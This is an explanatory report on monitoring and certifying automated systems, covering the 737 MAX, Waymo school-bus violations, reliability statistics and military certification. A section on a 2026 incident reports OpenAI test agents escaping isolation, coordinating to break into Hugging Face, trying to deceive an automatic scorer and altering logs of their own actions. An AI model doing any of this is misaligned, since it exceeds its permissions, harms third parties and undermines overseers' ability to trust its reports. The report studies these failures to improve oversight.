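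On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS responded to a stall that wasn't happening. Whenever the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

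Boeing had relied on the pilots as the backup monitor. It assumed in its safety analysis that they would recognise unwanted tail movements and respond within seconds. But the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. One bad sensor therefore triggered the wrong action and made it harder for the pilots to work out what was happening. American investigators pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movements without the other alarms. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but it didn't work on most of these aircraft because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display.

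Regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019, and American airlines could fly it again from late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The Lion Air sensors differed by almost four times that much. The comparison can't identify the faulty sensor, but it doesn't have to, because the aircraft can fly safely with MCAS off. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too large, and limited its strength so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

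### Waymo taxis and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had software to detect such buses, and its cars often did stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars which had stopped or were stopping then moved off before the bus had switched off its signals. The report also mentions features Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. The fault therefore seems to have been in the rule for when to drive on, not only in detecting the bus.

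Outsiders detected the violations that became public. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of media reports about a car in Atlanta. In Austin, the school district compiled its own list of 19 incidents, and in November an NHTSA official asked Waymo about them (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district also had video of a car passing a bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). The district worked as a monitor, but it had no authority to prevent violations, and Waymo refused its request to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school.

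Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The recall was a software update, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that every vehicle had received it by 17 November. The district's video of the car passing the bus dates from 1 December, two weeks later.

Another violation in Austin, in January 2026, involved a human monitor. The NTSB found that a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Designers of human oversight usually want a car to stop and consult a person, as this one did, but it then acted on a wrong answer. Waiting until the bus had retracted its stop arms would have caused only a short delay.

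In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the regulator's filing, reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The total is not public. The update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, since the period after 17 November was much longer than the part of the school year before it. To tell whether it did, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

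Waymo responded that it has improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it, and part of that period fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

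### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It published a technical report on the incident in August. Security software monitored the environment for unusual network and account activity. OpenAI could also monitor the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but it had mostly done this for coding inside the company and not for research tests.

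| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alert reported suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a shared service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, restricted access and resumed testing on 7 July |
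| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | Staff began an investigation and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

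OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face, the victim, had discovered the attack first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents assigned work to each other, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information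 for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part to help the others. A check for agreement between teammates, like Kaminka and Tambe's, would have missed this coordination.

Much of this began with a faulty specification. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to deceive the automatic scorer. In October, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reported an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. According to the analysis, an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or the scorer detected its cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its score.

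Some agents also interfered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and the alterations all appear to have been small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. These accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, a monitor that depends on records of an agent's actions needs a copy the agent can't change.

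OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of written reasoning to tests and training. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim has the same weakness as Uber's, because OpenAI already knew what to look for, and the company gives no false-alarm rate. Earlier detection may not have been enough, since staff had received an alert two weeks before the attack.

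Outsiders have not been able to check most of this. OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation, which excluded the company's safeguards and response. California has since sued the company. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

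### Comparing the causes

| Cause | Where it contributed |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Patriot's broad missile criteria; Uber's omission of pedestrians outside crossings; Waymo's rule for driving on; OpenAI's impossible tasks |
| Shared sensor | the 737 MAX sensor behind both MCAS and the pilots' false warnings |
| No authority to act | Volvo's disabled braking in the Uber car; the Austin school district |
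| Overloaded or inattentive person | the Patriot crew with a minute to decide; Uber's operator; the 737 MAX pilots |
| Nobody watching | the reasoning of OpenAI's agents; Uber's recordings of its operators |

Four of the five cases involved wrong specifications, which suggests that better sensors alone would not have prevented most of these failures. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg in time, and at least some of the Waymo cars had already stopped for the bus.

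In three cases, people were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes but were poorly placed to do so. The Patriot crew had little information beyond what their own system gave them, and the 737 MAX pilots got false warnings caused by the same faulty sensor that triggered MCAS. Uber's operator could have seen the road but wasn't looking at it. More training might have helped all of them, but the Patriot crew and the 737 MAX pilots also needed an independent source of information.

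How much authority a monitor should have depends on how reliable its information is and how much harm a mistaken intervention can do. Braking for no reason on an empty road is usually harmless, whereas pushing an airliner's nose down just after take-off can be fatal. The Uber car's software had too little authority because its designers feared false alarms and made it wait, while MCAS had too much because its designers let a single sensor trigger it repeatedly. The cases therefore don't support a general rule that monitors should have more authority.

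The table's five causes do not include misjudging an alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitor worked and the alert reached the right people, who had the power to stop the test, but they misjudged what it meant. A more sensitive monitor would not have corrected that mistake.

### The accidents that did not happen

No one investigates when a Patriot crew correctly holds fire or a Waymo car waits behind a bus, so these five cases can't show how often monitors work. It is also hard to tell from accidents alone which causes matter. Uber's operator was looking away before the crash, but if operators looked away just as often on uneventful trips, investigators could learn little from the crash about how much inattention raises the risk. They would need to compare it with a sample of ordinary trips, which Uber's cameras had also recorded.

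Hindsight also distorts how we see the alert of 27 June, which looks like an obvious warning now that we know about the attack on Hugging Face. To judge whether staff were careless, we would need to know how many similar alerts they received that month and how many of those were harmless.

A successful intervention can provide the same information as an accident if someone reports it properly. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. An extra pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. They recorded the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings in the maintenance log, but not the false stall warning or the switches they had used to regain control. Mechanics worked on the faults in the log, and the aircraft took off the next morning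 on the flight that crashed.

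## Evidence needed for permission to operate

When American regulators certified the 737 MAX, they relied partly on Boeing's incorrect assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS. Any authority that permits a machine to operate has to decide which claims about it need evidence, and how much. The authority may be a state regulator for a driverless car, and is usually the government buying it for a weapon. The simplest evidence is a record of operation without failures.

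### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). If the rate is high, a long run without failures would take a lot of luck, so we can rule out every rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which *λn* is about 3. After *n* hours without failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that

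failure rate ≤ 3/*n*

To show that an aircraft has no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would need to test it for three billion hours without such a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculated a figure of one billion hours, but that gives only an even chance that the next billion hours will be free of failures. A single failure during the tests would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

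| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The same rule applies to miles. American roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a target of one death per billion miles would make driverless cars about ten times safer than human drivers. To show that its cars meet this target, a company would need three billion miles without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 20 years. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this target ignores how the public would react to deaths caused by driverless cars, and that the cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.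 For a hundredfold improvement, the same fleet would need about 200 years.

Few records meet the conditions behind these figures, as Ladkin (2015) explains in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The software must face the same mix of inputs in future as it did in the record. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation in any way, but the software stopped working as intended soon after they switched on a jammer. Its hours of operation without jamming, however many, were no evidence of how it would operate with jamming.

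The record must also include every failure, because a monitor that misses failures can make the system look safer than it is. If the monitor detects only half of all failures, *n* hours without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 6/*n* failures per hour instead of 3/*n*.

Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the tests enough either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

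A manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by asking for permission for one year at a time instead of a lifetime. In its first year, a small fleet might fly only 100,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers who are already 95% confident that the design has no faults can support a prediction for that period with 10,000 hours of tests. If the year passes without a failure, those hours become evidence for operating a larger fleet the next year. They concede to Philip Koopman, a researcher on driverless car safety, that this method exposes early users to more risk than later ones, but they consider it acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. The method still depends on confidence in the design, which engineers can't get by inspecting a neural network but may be able to get for a simple monitor.

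### Two channels that fail together

Suppose the patrol aircraft's main software and its monitor each fail in one of every 10,000 situations that require a safe response. Engineers call such a situation a demand and each component a channel. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as a jammed signal. The probability that both fail is then about 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times higher than the 10⁻⁸ for independent failures. Removing every other fault from the monitor would hardly change this result. The 5% is only an illustration, but a designer who claims 10⁻⁸ is implicitly claiming that no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared.

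Channels that share no parts can also fail together, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, and each channel fails on 1% of those and on no others. Each channel then fails on one in 10,000 demands overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail on 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁶ of demands, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

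Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that experiments with separately written programs have repeatedly found this kind of dependence. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also treat it as well known that assessors can't simply multiply the two failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for very reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

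A second channel can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus flight controls with separately designed channels had accumulated an enormous number of flying hours, apparently without a critical failure. But it is hard to estimate in advance how much a second channel will help in a particular system.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which assessors can multiply two probabilities. In the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which Littlewood had helped to assess, either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might believe that it has no design faults and will never fail to shut down the reactor when it should. Littlewood and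 Rushby call a channel like that perfect. Since the assessor may be wrong about the backup, they call it "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of being imperfect.

Their argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. The probability of a system failure is therefore no higher than the probability that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect.
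4. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect backup imperfect, because the backup's design is the same on every demand. The two probabilities are therefore independent, and assessors can multiply them.

If *p*ₐ is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and *p*ᵦ is the probability that the backup is imperfect, then

probability of system failure ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

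The bound is cautious because it allows for an imperfect backup that fails every time the main channel does. A real backup with one obscure fault would usually still work.

In practice assessors don't know either probability, and a single doubt can affect their estimates of both. If they suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the system must do, for example, they should trust both channels less. Littlewood and Rushby represent all these shared doubts with a separate number, *C*, and assume that the system always fails if one of them is justified. The bound becomes approximately *C* + *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ. With plausible values of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the main channel and 10⁻² for the backup, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

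Better channels would barely reduce the total. If both channels had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because of *C*. British nuclear assessors apply a similar limit of 10⁻⁵ to claims about common causes. A manufacturer that wants to claim a lower probability needs evidence about the shared sensors and requirements, because more tests of the separate channels won't help.

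The claim of perfection also requires a backup simple enough to analyse thoroughly, preferably with a proof that its program matches its specification. The proof alone is not enough, since the specification may be wrong. If the backup fails even once during its final assessment, it is certainly imperfect, and the engineers have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of estimating a probability of imperfection, so they chose 10⁻² as a cautious example.

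Civil aviation already gives manufacturers some credit for a good monitor. Its guidelines grade software from Level A, which requires the most rigorous development, down to Level E. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a function needing Level A can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor.

### When the monitor acts without need

A monitor that can shut down a reactor can also do so unnecessarily, so assessors need separate evidence about how often it fails to act and how often it acts without need. For unnecessary actions, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would act unnecessarily.

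Suppose the patrol aircraft's main software does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its monitor is unable to detect some of these events. Ignoring shared causes, the rate of undetected dangerous events is then at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ an hour. There is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor contains a fault that makes it act unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, which adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ unnecessary actions an hour. If an unnecessary action is as harmful as a dangerous event, unnecessary actions create ten times as much risk as undetected events. The aircraft is still about 90 times safer than it would be without the monitor, but further work should go into preventing unnecessary actions.

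The harm a monitor can do depends on when it acts. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate the designers of one monitor had considered physically implausible. The monitor therefore treated the roll data as a sign of a faulty data link and triggered a reset. It had worked as specified, so a proof that it matched its specification would not have prevented the reset.

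Designers can also disable a monitor by trying too hard to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel system was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device was meant to warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should check something closer to the danger, in this case how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

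### Assurance cases

An assurance case lets authorities combine proofs, tests and operating hours into one decision. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the patrol aircraft, the main claim might be that it leaves its permitted area no more than once in 10,000 flying hours. Supporting claims might be that its measured position is accurate to within 30 metres, that the monitor always starts a turn early enough, and that the autopilot carries out the turn. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as calibration records, a proof and flight tests. The argument has to show that the supporting claims together are enough to establish the main claim.

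Bloomfield and Rushby describe four things that a case should establish:

- The requirements would keep the system safe in its real surroundings.
- The specification meets those requirements.
- The finished system matches the specification.
- Anything in the system that the requirements did not call for, such as unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

They consider assumptions about the surroundings, which include people, among the hardest parts to get right. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that safety arguments for aircraft electronics rely on automation handing control to a human when something goes wrong. An aircraft with fewer pilots, or none, needs a different argument wherever the old one relied on a pilot taking over.

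A case can also look thorough and be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to try to refute each case and accept it only when they can't think of credible new information that would overturn it. That helps if the reviewers are independent and have enough time.

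In their paper on AI, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to build a case for a system that contains a neural network. The "trustworthiness" approach seeks evidence about the network itself, for example from careful training and testing. The "dependability" approach assumes as little as possible about the network and relies on simpler components around it, or guards, to detect and contain its mistakes. They prefer dependability because they don't think anyone can currently show that a neural network is almost free of faults. But a guard for a driverless car has to detect pedestrians, which may itself require a neural network, so they accept a mixture in which simpler or different systems monitor the guards.

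The main civil standard of this kind for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but it sets no minimum number of test miles. After deployment, developers must also track measurements that could show a claim in the safety case to be false. For example, if the case claims that a car misses no more than one stopped school bus in 100,000, the company has to count both the buses and the misses. Without the number of buses, nobody can tell whether the software update in Waymo's recall helped.

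### Licences limited to tested conditions

An authority can also limit what it permits. Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, proposes "evidence-based licensure". A certifying body would license a system only within limits that tests had identified, and extend the licence as evidence accumulated. For some systems, the licence would cover only particular combinations of machine and operator, because a machine may be dependable only with a trained operator. This kind of licensing would need one continuous series of evidence, so Tate wants to end the separation between engineers' tests, official tests before acceptance and checks after deployment.

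A licence limited to particular conditions requires many hours of testing in those conditions. Suppose the patrol aircraft flies in five ranges of wind, four of visibility and three of sea traffic, with or without jamming, which makes 120 combinations. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours for each would take 120 × 3,000 = 360,000 hours. If the testers fly only 3,000 hours in total, and 1% of them are in fog with jamming, they have 30 hours in those conditions. Even if they see no failures in those 30 hours, they can rule out only rates above one failure in ten hours.

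Tate proposes collecting better evidence from each hour of testing by measuring how the machine reaches its decisions. The instruments that show why a vehicle hit a tree are just as useful for showing why it avoided one. If the vehicle avoided every test tree only by detecting dark shapes against snow, its perfect record would not carry over to summer. If the instruments show that it recognises trees in general, plans a path around them and follows that path, the certifying body has some reason to expect it to avoid a tree in a place it has never been. Tate argues that the body could be confident about untested situations because the system is "consistently acting for the right reasons".

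That confidence depends on whether the instruments show the real reasons for the system's decisions. An engineer can read the path that a planning program has chosen, but there is no agreed way to interpret a neural network's internal numbers. A network may also recognise trees correctly in every test while using a different feature from the one the engineers assume. Records of its internal state can help narrow down why it succeeded, but they can't make 30 hours in fog as strong evidence as 3,000 hours.

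### The Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends much of what Tate proposed, as non-binding advice for test teams. It describes task-based certification, in which testers divide a mission into tasks and certify the system for each one as it becomes ready, much as human operators qualify in stages. The patrol aircraft might first get permission to fly a fixed route by day, then to follow boats, then to fly at night. Testers would withhold permission for any task where the evidence was too weak. The department acknowledges that preparing test scenarios takes a lot of work and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

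The guidebook calls the recording of a machine's reasoning "cognitive instrumentation". Tools built into the system store its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then tell whether bad behaviour came from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor. But the tools are expensive and can produce more data than the testers can analyse. The department also warns that the tools may not make AI components understandable, and that the method currently lacks resources.

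In the guidebook, runtime assurance is a predictable "wrapper" around the software under test. It allows testers to try riskier manoeuvres. Several programmes can share one wrapper because it works with any software compatible with its interfaces. Records of its interventions can support certification.

As with the braking vehicle and the drones, the wrapper makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own verification. The department calls it a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe behaviour and check it in real time. The records can also be hard to interpret. If the wrapper never intervenes in 3,000 hours, the software may have behaved well, or the boundary may be too loose.

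### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, and unlike the guidebook it is binding. The version in force when the guidebook appeared dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

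A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and from three again before the armed forces may use it. These reviews are separate from the legal review that Article 36 requires of the treaty's members. Some weapons, including certain operator-supervised defences, don't need the senior reviews. The deputy defence secretary can also waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

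According to the Department of Defense, the directive's rules on testing include the following:

- Tests must be realistic and include analysis of unexpected behaviour.
- Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's AI using new data.
- After the first operational tests, the armed forces must keep collecting data and check that no later change has weakened a critical safety feature.
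- The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

These rules don't set a maximum failure rate. They require enough evidence for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks, so the officials decide how much is sufficient. It would be hard to choose one rate for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a small drone. But without a fixed rate, outsiders can't tell whether two weapons met the same standard, and an official under pressure to deploy a weapon can accept less evidence.

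### When the system or its surroundings change

A licence describes the system as its assessors examined it. If a patrol aircraft loses one of its two radios in flight, it may no longer meet the conditions of its licence, and nobody can reassess it before it lands. In 2018 Michael Fisher and colleagues proposed that systems should be able to certify themselves in such cases. The aircraft would store its requirements in a form that its software could check, and the software would repeat the check whenever the aircraft's condition or surroundings changed.

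In a simple version, the regulator would approve several sets of limits beforehand. With both radios working, the aircraft could patrol the whole area. With one, it could patrol only in areas from which it would reach home safely if that radio also failed. With none, it would have to fly home. The software would only detect which limits applied, and the regulator would still decide what was safe. A more flexible version could work out new limits for unforeseen damage, but it would be much harder to verify. Either version fails if the fault also disables the check, for example when the aircraft doesn't detect that its radio has stopped transmitting.

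This differs from self-certification by American carmakers, where people at the company judge whether its vehicles meet federal safety standards. The company can declare that they do without government approval, but regulators can later investigate and order a recall.

Software updates are more frequent than radio failures. Ten aircraft that each fly five hours a day need 60 days to collect the 3,000 failure-free hours that would demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. If engineers change the software every month, no version flies long enough to demonstrate that rate. The X-62A team changed its flight-critical software far more often than monthly over 21 flights.

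Critics worry that testers can't keep up. Under the directive, the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides which data the armed forces must collect after the first operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that it could leave the office unable to oversee critical programmes. The effect depends on whether the armed services, which also run their own tests, take over the work, though they have more reason than the office to want their own weapons approved.

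Engineers can reduce the work by separating the parts that change often from the parts that keep the system safe. If the main software changes every month but the monitor, its sensors and its backup controller stay the same, the evidence about the monitor remains valid. The testers then have to show that the update doesn't interfere with the monitor or take the aircraft into conditions it wasn't designed for. But an update that lets the aircraft recognise a new kind of boat changes its choice of targets. A monitor that only keeps the aircraft inside its area can't detect mistakes in that choice, so the testers need new evidence about those mistakes.
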